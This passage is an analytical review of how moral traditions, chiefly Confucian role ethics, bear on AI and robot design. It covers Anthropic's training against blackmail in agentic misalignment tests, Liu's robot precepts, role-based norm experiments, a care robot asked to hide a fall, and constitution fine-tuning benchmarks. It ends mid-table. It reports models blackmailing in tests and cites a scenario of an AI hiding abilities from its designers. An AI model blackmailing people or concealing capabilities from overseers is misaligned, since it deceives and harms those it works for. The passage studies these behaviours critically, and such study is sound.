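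Xie's sources don't support the claim about Wang. Xie cites a June 2026 *Economist* article, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*, only for the claim that Anthropic put Kantian ideas into Claude's constitution under the philosopher Amanda Askell. The article supports that claim but contains nothing about Wang, Lederman or Chinese philosophy. For the claim about Wang, Xie cites Lederman's paper on the introspective model. That paper interprets Wang's writings and appeared about three years before Haiku 4.5, so it can't be evidence of how Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5.

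Xie cites *Teaching Claude Why* for the results. The main text of the version on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog mentions neither Wang nor Lederman, and its account of Haiku 4.5 conflicts with Xie's. Anthropic trained only two released models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, on temptations resembling the test, and applied the newer methods to every released model from Opus 4.5 onwards. Haiku 4.5 may well have scored as highly as Xie reports, since Sonnet 4.5 nearly stopped blackmailing after the same kind of training. But Kutasov and colleagues found that this training on behaviour didn't generalise well.

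Daily Nous's *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) reported on July 6, 2026, that Lederman is joining Anthropic "to work on alignment and character". That was two months after the post and well after Haiku 4.5. Xie may have combined this news with the resemblance between Wang's doctrine and Anthropic's results. Somebody at Anthropic could have had Wang in mind earlier, but none of these sources shows it.

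### Whether the results support Wang

Sonnet 4.5 resembles the son in Wang's example who knows the right things to say about filial piety, because it behaved well in the cases it was trained on and worse elsewhere. Wang would have expected a model with a deeper grasp of why blackmail is wrong to avoid it even in situations it was not trained for.

An externalist would expect the same result. Before the extra training, the model could already identify its plan as blackmail. Wang Yangming would say that training gave it genuine knowledge that blackmail was wrong, while an externalist would say that it already knew this and that training gave it a motive it had lacked. The fall from 22% to 1% is consistent with both explanations. If Wang Yangming's defenders argue that the trained model must have genuine knowledge because it behaves better, they are again open to Wang Fuzhi's objection.

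Kutasov and colleagues suspect that stories and documents change which character the model takes itself to be playing. This third explanation involves neither knowledge nor motives in the ordinary sense. The reasons in the training examples might affect the model mainly by indicating what sort of character would give them. This would explain the effect of the name "Claude" and the improvement after stories unrelated to blackmail.

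Evidence for Wang's view that genuine knowledge and acting well go together would need a measure of genuine knowledge that doesn't depend on behaviour. Lederman's reading suggests checking whether the model has conflicting beliefs. Kutasov and colleagues report that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think, and that the difference persisted even in Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the agentic misalignment tests. If the difference reflects a conflict in its beliefs, then Opus 4.5 acts well in these tests without genuine knowledge, contrary to Wang's view. But the difference may reflect only the wording of the question.

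The same researchers found that models that recalled the constitution more accurately also blackmailed less. This is their closest result to Wang's claim, but the models were trained on different numbers of documents, and training on more documents could have improved recall and behaviour separately.

Wang might also have disliked the method. Anthropic's best results came from having models study documents and discuss other people's dilemmas before acting in any of their own. This looks rather like the two-stage learning he blamed for a generation of scholars who never acted. His defenders could reply that a language model is already acting when it writes advice, even though Ming scholars often wrote it to put off acting.

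Researchers could test Wang's claim more directly by looking for conflicts before a model faces any temptation. They could ask it about the same act in many wordings and compare its answers with its internal activity, much as Okcu and colleagues did for positions on a grid. If models with fewer conflicts then behaved better in unfamiliar situations, even when trained on the same amount of text, that would give Wang's thesis some support from machines. If consistent models gave in to temptation as often as the others, an externalist could reasonably say that they knew what was right and didn't care.

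## Robots designed around Confucian roles and precepts

None of those sources shows that Wang Yangming influenced Claude's training, but some philosophers and roboticists have openly based robot designs on Confucius's ideas. They mostly had in mind robots that talk to people in homes, schools and hospitals. One design turns the virtues of the *Analects* into a list of precepts. The other starts from a robot's relationships and derives from each one what the robot should do and say.

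### Seven precepts from the *Analects*

The list of precepts comes from JeeLoo Liu's *Confucian Robotic Ethics* (2023). She grants that Confucian ethics isn't a system of rules, so deriving rules from it takes some liberal interpretation. Robots also lack the sprouts of virtue that Mencius found in human beings. Liu still thinks that designers can give a robot principles that Confucians stress and a way to learn from experience, and that such a robot would qualify as an artificial moral agent.

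| Precept | Virtue behind it | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| CR1 | Loyalty (*zhong*) | First and foremost, fulfil its assigned role |
| CR2 | Reciprocity (shu) | Avoid causing people what they would dislike most, when it has other options |
| CR3 | Trustworthiness | Always speak and act in a trustworthy way |
| CR4 | Righteousness (yi) | Assess the situation flexibly and make the most appropriate decision |
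| CR5 | Humility | Be humble in manner and speech |
| CR6 | Respectfulness | Respect the task and the person it is talking to |
| CR7 | Benevolence (ren) | Help people who are trying to become morally better, unless this would violate CR1 and CR2; refuse to help with projects that would bring out their evil qualities or produce immorality |

Liu ranks only some of these. CR1 comes first, and both CR1 and CR2 override the duty to help in CR7. She doesn't say which of the other four should take priority if they conflict.

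She puts the role first because she thinks very powerful machines should be specialists. In her reading, loyalty in the *Analects* means loyalty to one's role, regardless of who one's superior is, and Confucius tells people not to meddle in the affairs of a post they don't hold (8.14). A nursing robot should therefore nurse its patients and not judge whether their lives are worth prolonging. A self-driving car should protect its driver, even if steering into a tree would save a bus full of schoolchildren.

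CR2 is hard to apply to a robot because shu requires people to consult their own dislikes, and a robot has none. Liu proposes programming in a ranking of human preferences. Physical harm would usually be near the bottom, but she thinks radical injustice could rank even lower, and that a robot with the right role might therefore join an uprising against it. This is surprising, since the robot must also be humble and, by her explanation of CR5 and CR6, never defiant.

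CR3 allows some lies, because Liu thinks that lying is sometimes the more virtuous choice. The robot would learn what trustworthiness requires from many examples of how trustworthy people behave. Under CR7, it helps only when asked and doesn't decide for people what would improve them. Liu leaves out filial piety, the devotion children owe their parents, arguing that it belongs to human families and that a robot devoted to its designer above everyone else would be dangerous.

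The list omits remonstrance, which a Confucian might expect it to include. Liu cites *Analects* 14.7, in which loyalty includes offering the ruler counsel, but none of her seven precepts requires a robot to offer any. Under CR7, an assistant could refuse to write the shop owner's email about the courier without mentioning that nobody packed the parcel.

### Liu's case against the rivals

Liu uses the trolley problem to compare her robot with three others. Asimov's first law fails because diverting the trolley injures one person and doing nothing lets five come to harm. She cites an experiment by Alan Winfield and colleagues (2014), who built a robot to keep other robots, standing in for humans, from falling into a hole. It succeeded with one "human", but with two, it paused so long in almost half the trials that both fell in.

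In Liu's version, a Kantian robot may choose only options that could be a universal law for other robots. She argues that it would need either human intuition or a huge databank of what would happen if every robot did the same, and would probably be paralysed. She also cites Ryan Tonkens's objection that Kant's moral agents are free and make their own laws, while robots obey their programmers. Tonkens also objects that anyone who built a Kantian moral agent to serve people would be treating it merely as a means, which Kant forbids.

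The paralysis comes partly from how Liu restates Kant. Her robot tests options instead of maxims, so it has to predict the effects of an act rather than check whether a plan would still work if everyone adopted it. The only fact a machine needs to reject the borrower's false promise is that lenders don't lend to people they don't believe. Tonkens's objection is also somewhat inconsistent, because if the robot isn't free, then for Kant it isn't an end in itself, and using it wrongs nobody.

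A utilitarian robot would choose whatever produced the most benefit or least harm for everyone involved. Liu worries that it would do so without the self-interest and affection that restrain people who call themselves utilitarians, and could therefore cause great destruction for a slightly better overall outcome. She also cites a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save more lives but preferred not to ride in one.

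Liu's own robot would divert the trolley if it were the driver or a railway worker, because limiting the damage would then be its job. If it were only passing by, it would do nothing, and it would never push anyone off a bridge. She thinks it is safer for robots to do nothing when acting and not acting both lead to harm. This rule is sensible for passers-by, but it doesn't help her car, which is already on the road and must take some path. The study also counts against her view, because its participants judged the self-sacrificing car, which CR1 forbids, to be the more moral one.

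### Attaching a norm to a relationship

The other design comes from a group of roboticists and philosophers then mostly at the Colorado School of Mines, including Qin Zhu, Tom Williams and Ruchen Wen. They adopt the role-ethics reading of Confucius. Williams, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *The Confucian Matador*, write a norm as follows:

$$N := R \wedge C \Rightarrow A$$

*R* is a set of people or machines in their roles, *C* is a set of conditions, which may be empty, and *A* is the action that suits the role. In the paper's example, if X is a police officer and Y is a driver (*R*), and X is on duty and Y is speeding (*C*), then X may give Y a ticket (*A*).

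A robot often can't determine whether the conditions hold, so each part of the norm also carries a lower and an upper probability. A robot with a poor view of the road might put the probability that Y is speeding between 0.6 and 0.9. The gap between the two figures represents the robot's lack of information.

In this first version, a role is a label on one individual, like a police badge. Confucian roles hold between people, so Williams and colleagues suggest storing them in pairs. If X teaches a course and Y is enrolled in it, the robot infers both that X is Y's teacher and that Y is X's student. It can then work out what it owes a particular person, and revise this when the relationship changes.

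They think only one of the five relationships that Confucians traditionally treat as basic, friendship, clearly applies to robots. They propose five relationships for robots: owner and ownee, supervisor and subordinate, expert and novice, teammates, and friends. A designer has to decide who has each relationship with the robot. A service robot in a public building might treat every customer as a supervisor, but its owner is usually one particular person.

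The designer must also decide what counts as benevolent in each role, and Williams and colleagues allow the use of other theories to do so. A robot could add up benefits as a utilitarian would, or follow a list of duties. They think the design remains Confucian because roles are its foundation. But if the robot uses a utilitarian calculation to determine what a good carer does, the role determines only whose good it looks after. In *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend* (2022), Wen, Han and Williams later turned the general idea into working methods, which they describe as the first computational approach to centre moral reasoning and communication on relational roles.

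### How a robot should object

Roles also give a robot something to say when it refuses. Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch a wallet that is lying unattended on a desk. It could answer that this would be stealing and that stealing is wrong. Or it could say that the wallet belongs to its friend Sean and that a good friend wouldn't take it. Williams and colleagues call the first answer Kantian and the second Confucian. (Kant would have wanted more of an argument.)

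How a robot reasons and how it explains itself are separate choices. A robot that reasons with a list of rules can still talk about friendship, though this would mislead people about how it decides. In 2020 the group also worried about language models such as GPT-2, which they thought produced likely text regardless of whether it was true. Language models have improved a lot since then, but their stated reasons can still be misleading.

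Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019), in *Confucian Robot Ethics*, argue that a robot that is someone's friend has a duty to object when that person proposes something wrong, because on the Confucian view friends help each other become better. The robot can ask a question ("Would you be a good friend if you did that?") or give a rebuke ("You are a bad friend for asking me to do that!"). They suggest that the question may prompt more reflection, while the rebuke shows more commitment to the role and provokes a stronger reaction. Confucian texts on remonstrance mostly favour the question, at least at first.

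Other findings from this research suggest that a robot's wording matters. When a robot responds to an ambiguous and unethical command by asking what the person means, people infer that it would be willing to obey. According to Williams and colleagues, they then also judge the act itself more acceptable. A robot can also respond too harshly. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation Response* (2022) cites an experiment by Jackson, Wen and Williams in which people thought less well of robots whose responses were out of proportion to the offence.

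Wen, Jackson and colleagues first compared the two kinds of reason in 2019. In the study, someone asks a robot instructor for help with cheating, and the robot objects with a question, a refusal or a rebuke. Its reason is either that cheating is wrong or that a good instructor wouldn't help. In the preliminary results, answers that mentioned the role made the robot seem better at its job. A Confucian would have hoped that they also made people more reflective, but they didn't.

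In a 2020 essay, *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, Zhu, Williams and two colleagues defended moral rebukes by robots. The philosopher David Gunkel welcomed the essay in a comment, *Shifting Perspectives* (2020), because most robot ethics gets stuck on whether a machine has the consciousness or feelings that a moral agent needs, while Zhu and colleagues ask whether a robot improves the "moral ecology" of the people around it. Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh had already argued that the moral standing of machines depends on their social relations rather than their inner properties. John Danaher had objected that this gives little guidance on how to treat anyone, and Gunkel thinks Confucian roles could supply that guidance.

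Gunkel also gently criticized the essay for describing a robot's long experience with its teammates as "deep learning", a term that refers to neural networks with many layers, not to learning over a long time. He objected, too, to the claim that a robot might gain "moral knowledge" and transfer it to similar situations. He doubted that the statistical patterns in a network are knowledge, and thought that knowledge that carries over between contexts brings back the general principles the Confucian approach was meant to avoid.

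He is right about deep learning, but his complaint about transfer goes too far. Mencius wanted King Xuan to extend what he felt for an ox to his subjects. To do this, the king had to see that the cases were alike, but he was not given a general principle. A robot that could not transfer anything it learned would have to learn about each wallet separately.

### Role-based reminders in four experiments

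The group's largest comparison consisted of four online experiments with 316 American participants. *Comparing Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms* (Wen, Kim and colleagues, 2021) is a short report of these experiments, and *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms* (Wen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is a full one, so the two papers are not separate evidence.

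Participants saw videos of NAO, a small humanoid robot, which asked them to count every "a", "an" and "the" in two passages from a book about trades published in 1847. Between the passages the robot gave them one of three messages:

- In the control group, it thanked them and told them to carry on.
- In the rule-based group, it added that they were obliged to provide high-quality data if they accepted payment.
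- In the role-based group, it reminded them that they were paid research participants, and that a good one helps researchers by providing high-quality data.

The researchers measured how people's errors and working time changed from the first passage to the second. In two of the experiments, they also used a questionnaire to measure changes in people's attitudes to doing paid work well, how much they thought others approved of it, and their intentions. The timing of the questionnaire varied between experiments. The researchers expected the rule-based message to work better in such a short session because a reminder of a role might take time to have an effect.

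They reported Bayes factors, which compare the probability of the data if the messages have an effect with the probability if they have none. Researchers usually take a factor above 3 as evidence of an effect and one below a third as evidence against it.

Two of the 16 overall comparisons showed a difference, and both favoured the role-based message. In Experiment 4, people answered the questionnaire after hearing the robot and before starting the second passage, and the role-based group's accuracy improved most. The Bayes factor was 15.1 overall, 17.6 against the control group and 7.8 against the rule-based group. In Experiment 2, people did the second passage before the questionnaire. The role-based group felt more positive about careful work than before, while the other groups felt less positive, with a Bayes factor of 3.1. Of the other 14 comparisons, eight gave evidence against a difference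 and six were inconclusive.

Wen and colleagues connect both results with the Confucian idea that people improve through reflection and practice. The questionnaire in Experiment 4 made people think about their role before they worked, and the second passage in Experiment 2 let them act on it before they gave their opinions. This explanation may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results. Experiment 1 also put the questionnaire between the message and the second passage, but found no clear effect on accuracy (0.49). They suggest that an earlier questionnaire had already made those participants more careful with the first passage, leaving less room to improve. The questionnaire also mentioned being paid to do a job, as the role-based message did.

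The researchers acknowledge that some findings could be false positives because they ran so many tests. The group sizes they give for Experiment 4, the more impressive result, add up to 108 people, but they report 105 participants. The robot appeared only on video, and a person who miscounts articles faces little moral temptation. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that reminding people of their roles works better than citing a rule, and the researchers didn't test whether a robot makes better decisions when it reasons about its own role.

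### The hidden fall

Suppose Mrs Lin, who is 82 and lucid, slips in her bathroom, bruises her hip and gets up by herself. Her care robot sends a report every evening to her son, who pays for the robot and manages her care. She agreed to the reports when the robot arrived, and they include a box for falls. She tells the robot to write "none" because she is afraid he will move her into a nursing home. If she had hit her head, the robot should call for help regardless of ethical theory, but she seems fine.

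A Kantian would test the maxim "When the person I look after asks me to, I will report that she hasn't fallen, so that her family won't worry." If every care robot did this, families would stop believing what was entered in the box, and writing "none" would no longer reassure them. The false entry therefore fails the test, as the borrower's promise did. Marking the box "withheld at her request" would pass, because it doesn't depend on the son believing anything untrue. Reporting the fall would also pass, because she agreed to the reports. But the robot would have to tell her first, because letting her think it was keeping her secret would deceive her.

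A utilitarian needs numbers, and the ones here are invented points for the total welfare that Mrs Lin and her son lose. A serious second fall would mean a loss of 100 points. The chance of one in the next year is 20% if nothing changes, and 10% if her son finds out about the first fall and has handrails fitted. If the robot reports the fall against her wishes, the humiliation and lost trust amount to a loss of 8 points. If she tells her son herself, she loses 2. The robot has a 70% chance of persuading her to do so.

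| What the robot does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Writes "none" | 0.20 × 100 = 20 |
| Reports the fall at once | 0.10 × 100 + 8 = 18 |
| Tries to persuade her, and reports the fall if that fails | 0.10 × 100 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 13.8 |

The role-based group hasn't published a procedure for a case like this, but its norms and the classical rules for remonstrance suggest one:

1. Identify the relationships. The robot is Mrs Lin's carer, and it also reports to her son.
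2. Check the conditions. She has fallen, she isn't in immediate danger, and she has asked the robot to hide it.
3. Work out what each role requires. A good carer protects her safety and her dignity, and someone who reports to a relative does so accurately.
4. Object in private, and gently. The robot could ask whether her son would want to know, and offer to help her ring him and ask for handrails instead of a nursing home.
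5. If she refuses, try again before the report is due.
6. If she still refuses, tell her that it can't write "none", and then record the fall.

In the group's notation, the fourth step would look like this:

$$\{\text{carer}(X,Y),\ \text{reports to}(X,Z)\} \wedge \{\text{fell}(Y) \wedge \text{asks to hide it}(Y)\} \Rightarrow \text{remonstrate}(X,Y)$$

The sixth step follows Xunzi, who tells sons to disobey orders that would endanger their parents. A designer who preferred the *Record of Ritual* would have the robot give in after its third attempt, as a son does in that text. A designer who saw the robot as a minister might have it stop sending reports, but the lack of reports would probably alarm the son more than the bruise would.

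Given these facts, all three approaches rule out the false entry and allow the robot to talk to Mrs Lin before it reports anything. For the Kantian, the robot would be exploiting the son's trust in a practice from which it exempts itself. For the utilitarian, the lie would make Mrs Lin more likely to end up in hospital. Under the role-based procedure, a good carer wouldn't write the false entry and owes Mrs Lin the chance to put the matter right herself. Talking to her is therefore a duty under that procedure, whereas the Kantian test only permits it and the utilitarian recommends it because it will probably work.

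The verdicts differ if handrails would lower the risk only from 11% to 10%. Hiding the fall then scores 11 points (lower is better), against 13.8 for trying to persuade her and 12 for succeeding. A utilitarian might object that the sum leaves out what happens if the son discovers the lie and stops trusting the reports. Adding 5 points for this raises the score for hiding to 16, so the robot should try persuasion first. If she won't be persuaded, hiding at 16 still beats reporting at 18. The Kantian test gives the same answer as before, because it doesn't depend on the size of the risk. The role-based answer now depends on whether a good carer reports every bruise, which the procedure doesn't specify.

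### When roles conflict

Mrs Lin's robot answers to two people who want different things. Zhu and colleagues raise a similar case, in which a patient refuses her medication and a robot must choose between improving her health and respecting her decision. They conclude that roles alone can't settle this and that a robot needs more fundamental principles. This is a large concession for a role-based design, though it is consistent with Daniel Bell's view that roles are a more reliable guide to what people mustn't do than to what they should.

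Korsgaard says people can resolve such conflicts by giving up one of the conflicting roles. A robot can't resign as Mrs Lin's carer, and she would be worse off if it did. Liu would avoid the conflict by giving each robot one role. This works for a robot that only mops floors, but Mrs Lin's robot was bought for a role that includes both caring for her and keeping her son informed, so CR1 supports both duties.

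Zhu and colleagues also suggest that a robot could start with general duties and refine them as it gets to know a household. This would help it learn that Mrs Lin hates fuss and takes advice better after lunch, but it might also learn that she is happiest when it keeps her secrets. A safer reply is to settle the likely conflicts in advance. When the robot arrives, she and her son could agree that it will report injuries but not visitors, and that a nurse will decide anything they haven't foreseen. The robot would then be following an agreement as much as a role, which a Kantian would probably find easier to justify than a Confucian would.

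### When the role is unjust

A robot could also perform a bad role perfectly. Zhu and colleagues report the philosopher Christine Swanton's point that "role" doesn't mean "good role", since a community may approve of a role that harms the people in it. Suppose the son tells the robot to stop his mother from phoning her friends. CR1 requires the robot to fulfil its assigned role, and CR7 requires it to refuse to help with anything immoral. Liu makes the duty to help give way to CR1, but she doesn't say whether the duty to refuse does too. If it does, whoever assigns the roles can make the robot do almost anything.

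Williams and colleagues see part of this danger. They suggest that robots which recognise the traditional relationship of husband and wife should treat it as one between spouses, without the patriarchal expectations. Wen and colleagues also admit that companies could use persuasive robots to push employees into overwork. Their robot told crowdworkers, who were earning about a dollar for every five minutes, that good participants work carefully. The researchers defend this because crowdworkers had told them that they took pride in careful work, but an employer might not ask workers what they value before using such a robot.

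Mencius's reply about the tyrant applies here too. A son who isolates his mother is not acting as a son, so the robot does not have to obey him in this. This is the right verdict, but to reach it the robot would need to know what the role of a son is for. Zhu and colleagues say that judgments about what is benevolent in a role will rest on norms that reflect a community's consensus. If most people in the mother's town thought that widows should do as their sons say, a robot that relied on this consensus would obey him and take away her phone.

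The simplest repair to Liu's list is to let the second half of CR7 override CR1. She could accept this without giving up much, since she put roles first to stop robots from taking on other people's jobs, and a robot can refuse to do wrong without taking on anyone else's job.

### Whether a machine could follow the precepts

Williams and colleagues doubt that anyone could program a robot to follow precepts like Liu's. They were discussing an earlier version with only three precepts, which correspond to CR1, CR2 and CR7. They argue that decades of research on Asimov's laws have shown a few universal rules to be too hard to compute and too ambiguous.

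The case of the hidden fall supports this. CR2 requires the robot to avoid what people would dislike most, but Mrs Lin dreads the nursing home and her son dreads a second fall. To compare the two, the robot would need a single scale for both people's dislikes, which the utilitarian also had to invent. CR3 requires trustworthiness, which doesn't favor either of them because both trust the robot. CR4 requires the robot to do whatever is most appropriate, but doesn't specify what that is.

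Liu says her discussion is conceptual and leaves the algorithms to others. She expects examples of good conduct to fill in the details. Williams and colleagues suggest that designers could also use her precepts to ask whether a robot, however it works inside, fulfils its role, avoids doing to people what they would hate most, and helps them become better. These are reasonable questions for an inspector, who can observe the robot for a month and ask Mrs Lin for her opinion of it.

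The role-based design is more precise on paper, but its formula has a similar gap. A robot can estimate the probability that Mrs Lin has fallen, but the designer has to specify what a benevolent carer would do about it. Storing roles in pairs does help the robot keep track of whom it has obligations to, which a list of precepts doesn't do.

Vagueness is less of an obstacle to building such a machine than it was in 2020, because a language model given the instruction "be trustworthy" can produce a sensible-looking decision about Mrs Lin without anyone defining the phrase. But vagueness still makes the machine hard to check. If two models are given CR3 and one reports the fall while the other hides it, either decision could be defended as following the precept, so her son could not tell from the precept whether his robot would report a fall.

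## Language models trained and tested on different moral traditions

If a language model is instructed to "be trustworthy", what it does about Mrs Lin's fall depends on what it has learned to associate with that word. A developer can influence this through the prompt, for instance by adding "Advise her as a Kantian would". This doesn't change the model itself, so the effect ends when the developer deletes the instruction. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples, has a more lasting effect. The developer can write a model constitution, have a model revise answers until they fit it, and train on the revised answers.

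A model can also pick up a moral outlook that nobody chose, because models learn from huge amounts of text that people wrote for other purposes. Chinese training text includes many discussions of what children owe their parents, and this may affect a model's answers when a user writes in Chinese.

### Four constitutions

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of moral theory affects how a model behaves in situations that its training didn't cover. They wrote four constitutions of ten articles each. Under the consequentialist one, only consequences make an act right or wrong. The deontological one, a basic version of Kant, forbids acts such as torture whatever the benefits, and recognises special duties to one's children and to people one has made promises to. Under the virtue constitution, drawn from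 Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, the assistant should judge each instruction rather than simply obey it. The "subordinate" constitution adapts Aristotle's account of the natural slave in the *Politics*. Its assistant takes its goals from humans and never decides what is ultimately worth pursuing.

The training went as follows:

1. The researchers started with Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, and trained it to be helpful but not safe.
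2. They gave it harmful requests, such as one for ways to ruin a coworker's reputation, and recorded its answers.
3. A much larger model, Hermes 3 405B, criticised each answer in light of one constitution and rewrote it.
4. They combined 500 requests and rewritten answers with 500 ordinary helpful examples, and trained a copy of the small model on them, holding back a tenth for checks.

For each constitution, the researchers trained one copy of the model on many kinds of harmful request, one only on requests about harassment, and one only on requests about illegal acts. They then tested all twelve copies on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. The original model had given harmful answers 92.1% of the time.

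| Constitution | Harmful answers after training on many kinds of harm | After harassment only | After illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

Training models to refuse harassment requests also reduced harmful answers to requests about chemical or biological harm, from 97.6% to between 31.9% (consequentialist) and 44.3% (virtue and subordinate). The researchers had removed anything about chemical or biological harm from the harassment examples.

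The ranking of the constitutions also depended on the training examples. Virtue did best when they covered many kinds of harm, and consequentialism did best when they covered only harassment. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should also choose a constitution by how well its effects carry over to unfamiliar cases. That is sensible, but two narrow categories and one small model are too little evidence to tell which theory carries over best. The most consistent result was the subordinate constitution's last place in every column, perhaps because an assistant that takes its goals from people has less reason to refuse them.

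All four constitutions led to the same verdict in the coworker case, a refusal. To test whether the models had also learned the theories, the researchers asked them whether they would say each of 360 statements, such as "I should try to maximize the happiness of as many people as possible". Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each reply agreed with the theory in question.

| Model | Agreement with utilitarianism | Agreement with deontology |
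|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 61% | 63% |
| Consequentialist, many kinds of harm | 82% | 13% |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 84% | 32% |
| Deontological, many kinds of harm | 16% | 63% |
| Deontological, harassment only | 35% | 96% |

None of the safety examples resembled these questions about ethical theory. But a model trained to refuse, for Kantian reasons, to harass people became much more likely to answer that duties hold whatever the consequences.

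The researchers summarise each model's change in a number they call its constitutional voice:

$$V_i = \Delta_i^{\text{self}} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq \text{self}} \Delta_{ij}$$

Here Δ is the change in model *i*'s agreement with a theory, in percentage points. A model's voice is the change for its own theory minus the average change for the other three. The consequentialist model with the wider training agreed with utilitarianism 21 points more than before and with the other theories an average of 28.1 points less, so its voice is 49.1. The deontological model with the same training agreed with deontology exactly as often as before, so its voice of 20.4 comes entirely from agreeing less with the other three theories.

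The test provides little evidence about virtue ethics, because the original model already agreed with 93% of the virtue statements. The deontological model trained on illegal acts reached 96%, higher than any of the virtue models. Most of the statements are probably too easy to accept, since a Kantian or a Confucian could also want to develop courage and patience. The judge was also inconsistent. When one consequentialist model endorsed building good character because it leads to good outcomes, the judge marked this as disagreeing with virtue ethics, but it marked a deontological model as agreeing for endorsing the same statement because it fits moral duty.

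### The missing fifth constitution

None of the constitutions is Confucian. The virtue and subordinate constitutions, both drawn from Aristotle, separate things that Confucians combine. Under the virtue constitution, helping people is good insofar as it exercises the assistant's own excellence. Under the subordinate constitution, the assistant exists to serve and lets others set the goals. A Confucian minister serves a state that isn't his own, but he is also supposed to tell the ruler when the state's goals are wrong.

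One of the test statements is "I should listen to direction from my superiors". Among the models trained on harassment, the virtue and deontological ones declined to endorse it, and the subordinate one accepted it without reservation. A Confucian model would probably accept it too, but add that a good subordinate speaks up when the direction is bad. A judge looking for agreement or disagreement might have marked that answer as ambiguous.

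A Confucian constitution wouldn't be hard to draft. Its articles could require the assistant to know whom it serves and what that person may fairly expect, to object early and in private when asked to do wrong, and to refuse orders that would disgrace the person giving them. Training all twelve models took only a few hours on one graphics processor, so adding three more would take little more computing. Measuring the result would take more thought, because the safety test records only whether an answer was harmful. It would score a flat refusal the same as a careful attempt to change the shop owner's mind.

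### Confucianism as four survey values

*PICACO* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes Confucianism, but in the prompt rather than the training. It uses the ten basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified through surveys in many countries. Its Confucian set consists of Benevolence, Conformity, Tradition and Security, and its liberal set consists of Universalism, Self-direction, Hedonism and Stimulation.

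The researchers derived the Confucian set from the Five Constants, a list of virtues that Han dynasty scholars developed from earlier tradition. *Ren* became Benevolence, *li* became Tradition, and *yi* became Conformity. They connected *zhi* and *xin* (trustworthiness) with social stability and therefore with Security.

Telling a model to express four values at once often doesn't work, because it neglects some of them or just mentions them by name. PICACO searches for a better instruction by trying to maximise a quantity called total correlation:

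$$TC = \sum_{k=1}^{K} I(v_k; y \mid x) - I(V; y \mid x)$$

In this formula *x* is the user's question, *y* is the answer, *v<sub>k</sub>* is one of the *K* values and *V* is all of them together. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The sum is large when each value shows clearly in the answer. The subtracted term penalises repetition and irrelevant detail.

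The program estimates these quantities because nobody can calculate them exactly for a commercial model. GPT-4o-mini scores how well an answer expresses each value, and a text-similarity measure identifies answers that copy the examples. The program generates answers to 50 questions and keeps the ten best for each. It then looks for an instruction that would make such answers more likely, and repeats the process for up to ten rounds.

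GPT-4o rated the responses to 800 other questions on a scale of 1 to 5. Without any instruction, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 3.41 on the Confucian values. A plain instruction to follow the values lowered this to 3.31, while PICACO raised it to 3.79, the highest score among the eleven methods. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, PICACO raised the score from 3.29 to 3.47, slightly below the 3.53 from a hand-written prompt with examples.

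These are modest gains on old models. GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored much lower on the liberal values without an instruction (2.66), but this doesn't show that the model is Confucian. Most sensible advice shows some concern for people's welfare and safety, and little of it has reason to mention excitement or sensual pleasure. Jiang and colleagues also found answers that scored well simply by naming the values, so they adjusted the Confucian and liberal scores for relevance.

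### Whether yi is conformity

Schwartz defines Conformity as restraining impulses "likely to upset or harm others and violate social expectations or norms". An assistant that tells the shop owner that nobody packed the parcel will probably upset the owner. But if the shop expects its staff to speak up, telling the owner violates no norm, and the false email would harm the courier. Remonstrance can therefore count as Conformity where people expect it, as they often expected it of a minister at court.

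The comparison fails when yi requires something that other people don't expect or want. King Xuan disliked Mencius's account of when relatives should replace a ruler, and few fathers would want the disobedience that Xunzi sometimes requires of sons. The beggar who refuses trampled food isn't trying to meet anyone's expectations, and most onlookers would expect him to eat it.

Jiang and colleagues describe yi as more than following rules and say that it takes insight into the situation. This description is better than the label they chose for yi, but in Schwartz's scheme independent thought belongs to Self-direction, which they assigned to the liberals. Their mapping of ren has a similar problem. Schwartz limits Benevolence to people with whom one has frequent contact and puts concern for everyone under Universalism. When Mencius told King Xuan to extend his kindness to his subjects, he was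 therefore asking for something this mapping counts as a liberal value.

PICACO's scoring would further disadvantage an assistant that remonstrates. The program adds the logarithms of the scores for each value, which ranks answers in the same order as multiplying the scores. Suppose a frank objection gets 0.8 for three values and 0.1 for Conformity, while a bland answer gets 0.6 for all four. The objection has the higher average (0.625 to 0.6), but its product is only 0.051, compared with 0.130 for the bland answer. Other things being equal, the program would search for instructions that produce the bland answer.

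Schwartz's values are convenient because researchers can compare them across countries, but the method doesn't require mapping yi onto them. It also accepts a value that the developer describes in ordinary words or illustrates with sample conversations. A developer could describe yi directly and include a conversation in which an assistant politely declines to blame a courier.

### Reasoning under a named theory

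A model may express a value without being able to reason from it. *MOREBENCH* (2025) tests moral reasoning with 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria written by 53 people with a background in moral philosophy. One scenario is about an AI system that could hide its therapeutic abilities from its designers in order to help more people in crisis. A good answer should consider the system's obligations to the patients who will rely on it. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and a language model checks which ones an answer meets.

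The criteria are supposed to reward good reasoning whatever its conclusion. As a check, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sides scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55).

A separate set of 150 scenarios tests whether models can reason within a theory when told to. The table gives the average scores of fourteen models for the reasoning they wrote before answering and for their final answers.

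| Theory | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
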